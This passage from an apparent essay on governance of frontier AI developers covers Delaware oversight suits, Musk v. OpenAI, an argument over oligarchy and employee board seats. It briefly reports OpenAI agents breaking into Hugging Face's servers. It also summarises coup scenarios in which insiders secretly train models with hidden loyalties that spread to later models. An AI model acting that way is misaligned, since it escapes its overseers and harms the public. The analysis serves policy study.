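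Jones Day thought *Marchand* reinforced the old rule without greatly changing it, and the limits on oversight claims are still considerable. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed most of a suit against directors of Citigroup, who had allegedly missed warnings about the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. The court wouldn't use an oversight claim to punish directors for misjudging a business risk, which it distinguished from letting a company break the law.

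### An AI company whose board heard nothing

Suppose the safety staff of a Delaware AI company discover that its new model can break into hospital networks without human help, and they tell the chief executive. No board committee covers safety, and two years of minutes contain nothing on the subject. The company releases the model, criminals use it to shut down hospitals, and the company pays $3 billion in fines and settlements.

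A stockholder who obtained those minutes would have a fairly strong claim. Dangerous capabilities are about as central a risk for an AI developer as listeria is for an ice cream company, and the directors apparently made no attempt to learn about them. The directors' fault would be that they had created no way for the chief executive's knowledge to reach them, since his knowledge alone wouldn't make them liable. The stockholder would still have to prove that this failure caused the company's loss. The directors would respond that they would have approved the release anyway, or that another company's model would have done the same damage.

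The claim against the directors would probably fail if the board had a safety committee that met every quarter and questioned managers, but the managers left this one finding out of their reports, because the directors had tried to oversee safety. The stockholder could sue the chief executive instead, because the Court of Chancery ruled in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have oversight duties too.

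OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to this second version, since both have safety committees. At OpenAI, the staff's May 2026 warning about agents reaching the internet never got to the directors, which is bad for safety but would help the directors in court. They would face much more legal risk if they had received the warning and ignored it.

Directors could also use the Citigroup ruling to argue that releasing a powerful model was just a business risk that went wrong. Blue Bell and Boeing were subject to detailed federal safety rules, but few laws specify how safe an AI model has to be. California requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, which gives stockholders a legal duty to point to, but it would be hard to prove that a company had broken a framework that says only that it "may consider" a pause.

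### Why harm to the public isn't enough

An oversight claim compensates the company for its own loss. If a model does $10 billion of damage to strangers and the company ends up paying $500 million, the claim covers that $500 million and perhaps some lost business, but not the strangers' other $9.5 billion. The money from the suit against Boeing's directors went to Boeing, and the bereaved families had to bring their own cases against the company.

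Outsiders can't bring the oversight claim because directors owe that duty to the corporation and its stockholders. An injured person can sue a director who personally took part in wrongdoing, but sitting on a board that failed to ask questions isn't normally enough. The one exception is that Delaware lets creditors of an insolvent company, including people it owes compensation, bring derivative claims. Victims of a disaster that bankrupts an AI developer might therefore have a right to sue its directors that victims of a smaller disaster lack. They would have to share whatever they recovered for the company with its other creditors.

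### Suing a public benefit corporation

The public can't enforce a public benefit corporation's balancing duty either. Only stockholders can, and only if they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. They can combine their holdings to meet this threshold but must meet it on the day they sue, according to FindLaw's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*. They must also meet the usual conditions for derivative suits, such as having owned stock at the time of the wrongdoing.

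Take Anthropic at its opening price of $111.50 a share, which valued it at about $2 trillion. Two percent would have cost $40 billion, so the $2 million test applies, and

$2,000,000 / $111.50 ≈ 17,937.2.

A stockholder would therefore have needed 17,938 shares, or about a millionth of the company. Two hundred people with $10,000 of stock each would also have qualified together. Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director, would not have qualified with the 9,410 shares he holds personally. If the share price halved after an accident, when people would be most likely to want to sue, the number of shares needed would double.

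The minimum shareholding once applied only to derivative suits, as the wording in Justia's *Derivative suits* (2019) shows, so a stockholder might have tried to avoid it by suing in her own name. It now also applies to "any other type of action", but only in suits over the balancing duty. Someone with a single share can therefore still bring an ordinary oversight claim against the directors of a public benefit corporation.

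Meeting the threshold to sue does little for a stockholder. Courts strongly protect a balancing decision that is informed and impartial, as *Drakes Landing* showed. Even if the directors lose, Delaware's default rules let a company's charter spare them from damages for failing to strike the balance, unless they had a conflict of interest. A judge would more likely order them to reconsider.

The Delaware Code allows a company to make the duty easier to enforce by committing in its charter or bylaws to a third-party standard or a periodic outside certification of its public benefit. Either would give a court a firmer basis for judging the directors. A suit over OpenAI Group's rule that safety comes before profit might be exempt from the 2 percent minimum, because that rule forbids balancing instead of requiring it, but this is untested.

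### What stockholders have won

Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, according to JD Supra, which called the amount "staggering". Insurers paid it.

The closest case at an AI developer concerned privacy at Meta. Stockholders began suing in 2018, after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. They alleged that the directors had knowingly let the company violate a 2012 privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, and had then overpaid in a $5 billion settlement with the commission to protect Mark Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants, who denied wrongdoing, included Zuckerberg and Hastings, then a former Facebook director. The stockholders wanted about $8 billion. The parties settled on the second day of trial, in July 2025, before Zuckerberg had testified. The amount, $190 million, was made public later.

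The settlement is large for an oversight claim, but it is less than 4 percent of the federal settlement. By settling when they did, the defendants also avoided explaining themselves under oath in open court. The suit, which took seven years, therefore produced a consequence but little of the explanation that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

Stockholders can also challenge deals that favor a controller. Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, sued over the pay package that the company gave Elon Musk in 2018. In 2024 the Court of Chancery ruled that Musk was Tesla's controlling stockholder and had failed to show the package was fair, and it ordered Tesla to cancel it (O'Connell, 2025, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Tesla Compensation Package*). The package was then worth about $56 billion.

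The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package on 19 December 2025. The justices held that canceling it was the wrong remedy because it left Musk unpaid for six years of work. They awarded Tornetta $1 in nominal damages and cut his lawyers' fee from the lower court's $345 million to four times their normal charges, according to Bell, Kristy and Grasso in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*. The reduced fee was roughly $54 million.

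The Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package, but it didn't find that Tesla's directors had behaved properly. Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk’s Pay Package* stresses that the justices did not overturn the lower court's rulings on liability. Future plaintiffs can still cite the lower court's reasoning about directors who are too close to a powerful chief executive, but a judge may be unable to undo a pay deal once the executive has done the work.

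### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk was the plaintiff in the most prominent suit against an AI company's leaders. He sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman as a donor, not as a stockholder, saying they had betrayed the charity to which he gave $38 million. His claim for breach of charitable trust depended on whether his gifts had come with binding conditions about how OpenAI would use them.

In 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk's request to block OpenAI's restructuring because whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she let the claim go to trial in 2026. Musk wanted more than $130 billion paid back to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the restructuring undone, according to Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he had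 attached no promise to his donations and had himself pushed for a for-profit arm.

On 18 May 2026, after about 90 minutes of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The time limit was three years for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Musk had dropped an earlier state case and filed this one in August 2024, so the harm he alleged had to date from after August 2021 for breach of trust and after August 2022 for unjust enrichment. He said he had grasped what OpenAI was becoming only in 2023, but the jury thought he knew enough by 2021.

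Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that the claims had been filed too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary that follows the case into August. Musk said he would appeal, but because his antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still undecided, he first needed the judge to issue a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. He asked for one on 19 May, but by Mondaq's account she had not granted it and he had not filed a notice of appeal. Meanwhile, a mediator was trying to settle the whole dispute. News reports in July of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concerned a separate trade secrets suit by Musk's company xAI, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

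The case put a great deal of evidence on the public record, including Ilya Sutskever's account of Altman's dismissal and Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models. Few other people could have brought it, because a donor can sue only over a gift with conditions attached, and most of the public has never given OpenAI anything. The attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue without having donated.

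### How Delaware and Texas narrowed the suits

The 2024 Tesla ruling angered Musk and other founders, and some companies left Delaware or threatened to. Sherman and Neely (2025) write in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Recission of Musk’s 2018 Equity Award* that the ruling helped fuel this "DExit" movement. Delaware's legislature responded in March 2025 with amendments that made stockholder suits harder to win.

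Under one of the amendments, a stockholder without a majority of the votes must hold at least one-third of them to count as a controlling stockholder. Musk had about 22 percent of Tesla when he got his pay package, so under this rule Tornetta would have lost the argument that Musk controlled the company, on which most of his case depended. The amendments also made it easier to protect a controlling stockholder's deals from challenge.

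The other change, which matters more for safety, limits the records that stockholders can get under Section 220. They now generally get only formal records, such as minutes, materials prepared for the board and directors' independence questionnaires. They can get emails and other informal messages only in limited circumstances. This does little harm to a claim like *Marchand*, which a stockholder can support with minutes that record no discussion of safety. It does much more harm to a stockholder who suspects that directors heard a warning privately and ignored it, because the proof may be in a message that never went into a board file.

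Delaware's amendments cover Meta, Alphabet, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI Group, which are all incorporated there. Microsoft is incorporated in Washington State, so neither Delaware's amendments nor Texas's apply to it.

Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, went further in May 2025 by letting listed companies require stockholders to hold up to 3 percent of the shares before bringing a derivative suit. Tesla, which had moved to Texas, adopted the full 3 percent almost immediately. At a company worth $1 trillion, that is $30 billion, more than nearly any outside investor owns in one company. Tornetta could not have met this requirement with his nine shares. Texas also requires stockholders of listed companies to show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. It isn't clear that a board's failure to ever ask about safety would count as any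 of these. SpaceX's own rules also send some disputes to arbitration, so its directors have much less to fear from stockholders than Anthropic's or Meta's do.

### The case against these suits

Defenders of the changes say that derivative suits mostly benefit lawyers. Roberta Romano's 1991 study *The Shareholder Suit* gives this claim some support. Only about half of the settlements she examined brought in any money for the company or its stockholders, but the lawyers got fees in about nine out of ten. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group that filed a brief in the Tesla appeal, also warned that upholding the first ruling would "invite wasteful litigation" and "dampen innovation", according to its *In re Tesla Inc. Derivative Action* (2025).

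Her cases are old, and many ended before oversight claims existed. Lawyers also take these cases without knowing whether they will be paid, and without those lawyers hardly anyone would sue over a gain of $2.50. Still, $54 million in fees for a case that won $1 in damages is hard to defend to Tesla's stockholders, whose company has to pay it.

The worry that lawsuits discourage risk-taking is more convincing for suits over pay and other deals with controllers, where directors may have to prove in court that the terms were fair. An oversight claim requires bad faith, so directors who ask hard questions about a model and then release it face little risk of liability, even if they turn out to be badly wrong. Directors also rarely pay from their own pockets. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of public companies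 had done so, because companies and insurers covered the rest. Lawsuits therefore probably influence directors less than either critics or supporters expect.

Oversight claims can also reward boards for record-keeping, because a board that holds four well-documented safety meetings a year is hard to sue whether or not the meetings make any model safer. Boeing's settlement went beyond record-keeping by requiring the company to add a director with safety experience and appoint an ombudsman to hear concerns from employees who worked on aircraft safety.

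## Whether control of frontier AI is an oligarchy

The public can't vote for an AI company's directors and can rarely sue them, so whoever picks those directors has some power over people who never agreed to it. Critics increasingly call this an oligarchy. The word fits some of the facts, but people also apply it to things that can exist without an oligarchy.

### What would count as an oligarchy

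Oligarchy means rule by a few. Aristotle added in the *Politics* that the few are rich and rule for their own benefit, and he thought their wealth mattered more than their number. The political scientist Jeffrey Winters also puts wealth first, defining oligarchs in *Oligarchy* (2011) as people who can use enormous personal fortunes to defend their wealth and position. They don't have to hold office, so a democracy can have oligarchs too.

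These definitions apply to different people in AI. Mark Zuckerberg easily fits Winters's definition. Anthropic's trustees don't, since their role gives them no stake in the company, but they are among the very few people who choose its board. Rule by a few is the better test here because the question is who decides.

In an oligarchy, a small group makes decisions that bind or endanger the public and that the public can't undo. Market concentration, founder control and great wealth can each help a small group to rule, but they don't amount to oligarchy without such decisions. A market with few sellers is an oligopoly, and governments can still overrule the sellers. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the world's large airliners, but US regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. A founder can hold every vote in a company that does nothing of public importance, and someone can be enormously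 rich without deciding anything for anyone else.

### Who has used the word, and for what

People have worried about concentrated control of frontier AI since the companies' early years. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, their fellow co-founder at OpenAI, that the lab existed partly to prevent a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence. They objected to any structure that would let Musk become the dictator.

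The word "oligarchy" became common in US politics later. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Joe Biden warned of an oligarchy taking shape in America and of a "tech-industrial complex". Senator Bernie Sanders then toured the country under the slogan "Fighting Oligarchy", speaking mostly about billionaires' influence over elections and government.

By late 2026, writers with little else in common were using the word "oligarchy", or a variant of it, about AI. The columnist Joel Kotkin, in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), accused "tech oligarchs" of seizing a chance to consolidate their economic and political power. Merchant's *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026) discusses how workers could beat the "tech oligarchy". *Techno-oligarchy*, a column in the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, is about companies that run infrastructure governments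 can't do without. Stronger unions might satisfy Merchant, but they wouldn't reduce governments' dependence on companies for infrastructure such as satellites. None of these complaints depends much on who sits on a board, so the narrower claim that control of frontier AI is an oligarchy needs its own argument.

### The argument

1. Frontier AI gives the people who control it power over matters of public concern.
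2. Only a few companies have it.
3. A few people control each of those companies.
4. The people affected can neither remove the controllers nor restrain them.

If all four are true, a few people rule everyone else in at least one important area. If the fourth is false, frontier AI is closer to the airliner business.

### How much public power the companies have

AI developers already make decisions with large public consequences. When a new model can find flaws in important software, its developer chooses who gets it first, and therefore whose systems get repaired before attackers have something similar. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects more institutions to depend on AI developers in this way. For example, auditors may need AI to catch people who use AI to commit fraud, and armies may need it to counter other armies' AI. Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies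 Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, argue that governments increasingly exercise their authority through systems that private firms built, but that companies aren't replacing the state.

Influence of this kind is still much weaker than the power to govern. The Daily Sabah column compares SpaceX with the East India Company, a trading business that acquired an army, collected taxes and governed territory. SpaceX's Starlink satellites can keep soldiers in contact on a battlefield, which gives Musk leverage over any government that relies on them. But neither he nor the head of any other AI company can tax or imprison people.

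The companies' hold on ordinary users may grow. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, von Thun (2026) points out that people can switch between chatbots quite easily but would find it much harder to leave an agent that knows their preferences and uses their bank account, calendar and email. He thinks the market could tip toward monopoly or oligopoly, because Google, Meta and Microsoft can bundle agents with products people already use. His forecast concerns a market only months old, and he directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

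### How few companies and people

The second premise is the easiest to accept, because even a generous count of the companies is small. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts the number at five, and attributes this to the cost of computing and to a feedback loop in which more data makes better models, which attract more users, who generate more data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts perhaps four frontier projects. Chinese developers would add several more.

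The table shows the smallest group that could choose most of the directors at each of the five best-known developers. The numbers are calculated from company filings and governance documents, on the assumption that Anthropic's trustees and the OpenAI Foundation's directors all take part and decide by simple majority.

| Developer | Who can choose most of the directors | Smallest number of people needed |
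|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Elon Musk | 1 |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 1 |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 2 |
| Anthropic | Most of the trust's five trustees | 3 |
| OpenAI | Most of the Foundation's eleven directors | 6 |

Twenty people hold these powers, and 13 of them would be enough to choose most of the directors at all five companies. Adding the two chief executives not already counted, Sundar Pichai and Dario Amodei, brings the total to 22. Microsoft has no comparable group because nobody controls its votes.

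These people don't govern together. Musk has spent years suing Sam Altman, and Page and Brin compete with everyone else on the list. Choosing directors is also different from running a company, as OpenAI's board found in 2023. The count is best read as the number of people who could lawfully replace those in charge.

Control by a few people isn't unusual either. In *Political Parties* (1911), the sociologist Robert Michels found that a few leaders ran even Europe's socialist parties, which were committed to democracy. He concluded that every large organization ends up this way and called this the iron law of oligarchy. If he was right, the third premise is true of nearly every bank and hospital. It matters more at an AI company because of what those few people decide, so the third premise adds little to the argument without the first.

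### Investments, cloud contracts and board seats

Five companies check one another less if they own each other's stock or depend on each other's computers. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The FTC put the total investment at more than $20 billion and noted that all three cloud companies also develop their own AI models.

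FTC staff published the results in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025) and took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. They found that the cloud companies had varying rights to be consulted by the developers, to exercise some control over them and to keep some of their business exclusive, according to *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). Tech Monitor reported that exclusive terms make it harder for a developer to switch suppliers, and that the partners also share sensitive technical and business information. The law firm Troutman was unsure how much the findings would matter under the Trump administration (*Cloud and Competition Policy*, 2025).

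These contracts probably affect competition more than the shareholdings do. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, or at least 7 percent of a company then valued at about $1.5 trillion. If Google takes a dollar of value from Anthropic by winning a customer, it loses about 7 cents on its shares, for a net gain of about 93 cents. Microsoft, which held about 27 percent of OpenAI after the recapitalization, would lose about 27 cents for each dollar it took from OpenAI. Both still have good reason to compete. But a developer that gets its computing from a rival can't easily switch suppliers, and the rival may learn how the developer works.

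AI firms across the wider industry also invest in one another. Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics* summarizes a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. Between 2021 and 2025, other AI firms supplied 55 percent of the investment that AI firms received. Only about 16 percent of deals were between firms that also bought from or sold to each other, but those deals made up 46 percent of the value, so they were on average about four and a half times as large as the rest. The figures cover chipmakers, data centers and app companies as well as frontier developers, so they are better evidence about the industry's finances than about who controls a particular model.

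Direct ties between boards are weaker. US antitrust law generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership, but kept its investment. Some people, including Paul Christiano and Reed Hastings, have moved between the companies. Such moves spread knowledge and friendships, but they don't give anyone a vote at two companies at the same time.

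The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, thinks the infrastructure matters most. Soon after OpenAI reinstated Altman in 2023, the institute's leaders, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, wrote an article for *MIT Technology Review* with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. They argued that nearly every AI start-up depends on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing, customers or both. If they are right, a table of who elects each board leaves out some of the most influential people. Their argument fits the events at OpenAI well, since Microsoft had influence there but no vote. It fits Anthropic less well now that the company can play two large cloud investors off against each other and raise money on the stock market.

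### Whether the public can remove or restrain them

Nobody outside these companies can remove the people in the table, and at Meta and SpaceX even the other stockholders can't. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a newsletter post from November 2026, makes the more basic complaint that nobody asked the public whether to build such a technology. Amodei says legitimate democratic processes should govern AI. But the post also quotes him saying in February that he wouldn't yet give legislatures a part in writing the document that sets out his model's values, because legislatures work too slowly. His co-founder Jack Clark has written that "capex-intensive AI is therefore anti-democratic", meaning that only very large companies can afford to build it.

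The fourth premise, about restraint, is false as a statement about what governments could do. A state attorney general is suing OpenAI, European regulators can question it, and Congress could pass a licensing law. But the premise is much closer to the truth about what governments have done so far. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Donald Trump that recommends internal controls and hands audits to the companies' own boards. At Meta, those audits would go to directors whom Zuckerberg can replace. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the accord names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties.

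Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, took a similar view in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that companies can't reliably govern themselves under pressure to make a profit, and that governments must step in.

The argument shows that small groups control companies with great public influence, and that the law limits this control, but only weakly. It doesn't show that those groups already rule anyone. The most serious version of the worry is about what they could do later.

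### How a small group could use AI to seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a leader or small group seize a country. Seizing a country has always required help from many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who could refuse. AI systems that did their work would remove that obstacle. First, a leader could openly build AI systems that obey him personally and put them in the army or the civil service. Second, insiders at a developer could secretly train a model to serve them, and the model could pass that loyalty on to later models it helped to build. Third, a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons.

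*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also treats automated armies as a risk, and notes that the people plotting to seize power could be foreign enemies, employees of the companies that build the systems, or leaders already in office.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a sensible standard for claims like these. Concentrated power is not itself a catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual corrections fail. Davidson and colleagues explain why corrections fail better than most, because many of them depend on somebody refusing an order. Their scenarios still need AI far more capable and reliable than anything now in use.

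The table of controllers is a poor guide to this danger, because an engineer with access to training could plant a hidden loyalty without owning any shares. A board can help by having someone check for hidden loyalties, but only if the chief executive can't cancel the check. This protection is weaker at a company where the chief executive chooses the directors.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed AI companies among the actors who might use AI to seize power, because they control data centers, know their models best and can influence enormous numbers of users. He thought they mainly lacked a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

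*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, roughly a third of the total, and most of the rest involve a head of government. Nonplus, a pseudonymous forecaster, calls the inputs gut estimates, so the ranking is more useful than the numbers. The ranking is plausible, since the state would probably notice if a firm were gaining that much power and could try to stop it.

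### Rivalry, open models and wider access

The best reply for now is that no company has a secure lead. OpenAI was well ahead of everyone in early 2023, when Anthropic was two years old and had yet to release a model to the public. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other for about two years. That November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and was three points behind on another. Customers can go elsewhere if a company holds back a useful product or treats them badly.

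Rivalry protects customers better than bystanders, though. It gives each company a reason to move faster, and it may increase the chance that somebody makes a terrible decision. Suppose each of five companies independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing a catastrophic model. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent.

In this invented example, a single company would carry a 10 percent risk, but nobody could compete with it or easily stop it from abusing its position.

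The lead may also not stay small. Cotra argues that once AI does most AI research, the same gap in time will become a much larger gap in capability. A company three months ahead today has three months of ordinary progress on its rivals. If research ran ten times faster, it would have

3 × 10 = 30 months

of progress at today's pace. Everyone else might then need that company's AI to defend themselves against it. This depends on how fast AI really speeds up research, and a rival whose research accelerated just as much would still be only three months behind on the calendar.

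Open models are a second reply, since anyone can download and run them and no board can recall them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. On that evidence, a monopoly on any particular capability wouldn't last long. But three months could be a long time if Cotra is right about the pace. Most open models also come from large companies, which can stop releasing new ones at any time. And comparisons like Epoch's leave out models that developers use only internally.

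Altman argued in a post published alongside OpenAI's listing announcement in June 2026 that AI should spread broadly rather than be controlled by a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Cheap access is valuable, but it gives a ChatGPT subscriber no say in what OpenAI trains next, when it withdraws a model or what it keeps for itself.

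Cotra proposes a stricter form of distribution that would require companies to sell any model they use internally. This would directly address secret leads, but it would also put every dangerous model on the market, including ones like the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. Her other proposal avoids this problem by requiring companies to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls that stop a chief executive from secretly training them to do otherwise. Both proposals would need an outsider to check compliance.

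### Whether governments disperse control or join it

Most of these replies eventually rely on the state to stop a company, as does nonplus's low estimate for company leaders. But a government can also help a company or use it, and nonplus ranks a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company as one of the two most likely routes to extreme concentration of power. The other is an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI.

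Both happened at Nvidia within a week. The White House helped Jensen Huang get his job back, and Trump boasted about it. But Observer reported that California's attorney general had subpoenaed Nvidia on 19 November, three days before the directors voted, over whether its chips or confidential information had reached China. After Huang returned, the attorney general's office said its questions were still open, and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded the names of the officials who had spoken to the board. The government officials involved had separate powers and different views, and the president couldn't stop them all.

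There is plenty of weaker evidence that state and company power are merging. IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026) covers a warning that David Rothkopf, a former Commerce Department official, gave after Musk's companies received two federal approvals on 25 November. One allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for computing in orbit. The article points out that neither approval proves favoritism. The government's power to grant such permits also gives it leverage over Musk.

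Full public control would also have dangers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership between companies and a US-led group of allies, which might eventually conduct all of the largest training runs. The paper concedes that this would concentrate power further, from perhaps four projects to perhaps one. Amodei told CBS in September that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company, and that he would prefer some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments. He expected this to take years, but Obsolete objects that he has also said extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year.

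Some critics suspect that companies want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on a conservative site, claims that the auditors Amodei wants would come from a network of groups with ties to Anthropic. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the general charge by pointing out that independent experts are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. He adds that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can still write rules that suit them, so the rules should be judged by their effects.

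According to Hot Air, the principles that Anthropic's Dario Amodei set out in late November would let the government block the training of a dangerous model as well as its release. But Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* describes a leaked draft of a federal bill, privately circulated by Anthropic, that would make this power very hard to use. The commerce secretary would have to approve each case personally and prove to a single federal court in Washington that the risk was imminent. An order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. Requiring a judge's agreement is a reasonable protection against a president who wants to punish one company and reward another. But the draft would also stop states from halting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so if the commerce secretary sided with the company, no state official could step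 in.

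## Proposals to give employees and the public seats, votes or shares

A law that lets one official stop a dangerous model does not work if that official sides with the company. Some reformers would rather give employees or the public power inside the company, through board seats, a citizens' assembly or shares. Their proposals differ mainly in who picks the representatives and whether the representatives' decisions are binding.

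### Employees on the board

Germany has the best-known system of employee directors, called codetermination. A large German company has a management board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints and dismisses the managers. Employees elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 workers and half at companies with more than 2,000. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer list Austria, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden among the countries that have since adopted employee directors.

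Employees hold half of the seats but have less than half of the power. If the supervisory board can't elect its chair by a two-thirds majority, the stockholders' representatives choose the chair alone, and the chair has a second vote to break ties. Suppose that on a board of 20, all ten employee directors want to delay a product and all ten stockholder directors oppose the delay. The first vote is 10 to 10, and the chair's second vote then defeats the delay 11 to 10. To win, the employee directors need at least one stockholder director to vote with them. One is enough even to dismiss the chief executive, though that can take several rounds of voting.

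Senator Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would bring a weaker version to the United States. Companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue would need a federal charter, and their employees would select at least 40 percent of directors, according to Common Dreams. Warren last reintroduced the bill in December 2024, according to her office's *Warren Renews Fight for Economic Growth That Benefits Workers* (2024), and it lapsed when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

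At frontier developers, the 40 percent rule would take board seats from the bodies meant to protect the company's mission as well as from investors. OpenAI's foundation appoints all nine of the company's directors and would have to give up four. Employees would elect three of Anthropic's seven directors. If the trust kept its four seats, the founders and public stockholders would have none to fill.

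The best evidence on what employee directors do comes from a change in German law. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, studied a reform that abolished the one-third rule for stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for slightly older ones. They compared companies founded just before and just after the cutoff, which should otherwise have been similar. As a check, they made the same comparison among limited liability companies, whose rules hadn't changed.

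Jäger and colleagues found that employee directors had no effect on wages or on labor's share of income. Companies with employee directors also had 40 to 50 percent more long-term capital, according to a summary of the work. This seems closer to the opposite of what opponents of codetermination had feared, which was that owners would build fewer factories because workers with board seats would demand higher pay once the factories were built. *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, an overview from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes the effects of codetermination as relatively moderate.

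Employee directors probably wouldn't ruin an AI company. The study is much weaker evidence on whether they would make one safer, because it measured pay and investment, and because directors with a third of the seats can't outvote the rest.

### Whether AI staff can stand for the public

Employees usually know about a danger first, as OpenAI's employees did before the Hugging Face break-in. An employee director could warn the board directly instead of relying on several managers to pass the warning on.

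But employees of frontier developers often own a lot of stock. If a delay would cut the share price by 4 percent, a researcher with $5 million in shares would lose $200,000 by voting for it, while a member of the public with no shares would lose nothing. OpenAI's staff had both money and loyalty at stake when they forced their board to take Sam Altman back in 2023. Anthropic weights its employees' special votes toward those who have pledged stock to charity, which may reduce the problem, but these employees still depend on the company for their jobs.

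The researcher also faces the same risks from AI as everyone else, and many AI staff have given up money to warn the public. But it is hard to predict whether employees would put their finances or the public interest first in a secret ballot of several thousand people, most of whom don't work on safety. Many of the contractors who label data and test models would not be able to vote.

Employees can influence a company without board seats. In July 2026 AI staff tried to do so with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and by September Altman and Dario Amodei had both backed proposals to pace development deliberately, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The letter may have helped, but OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face that July, which would have given both men a reason to change course even without the letter.

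Individual employees can report a danger to the authorities, but a company can use their shares to discourage them from speaking out. Vox's Kelsey Piper revealed in May 2024 that OpenAI had told departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize it or risk losing stock they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after her report.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and share its reports with their directors at least every quarter, which gives boards a source of information besides the chief executive. The law's main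 gap is that an engineer outside the safety teams who discovers a danger has to rely on general whistleblower law. Quarterly reports could also arrive far too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took only a week to get from a restarted test to Hugging Face's servers.

### Directors for the public

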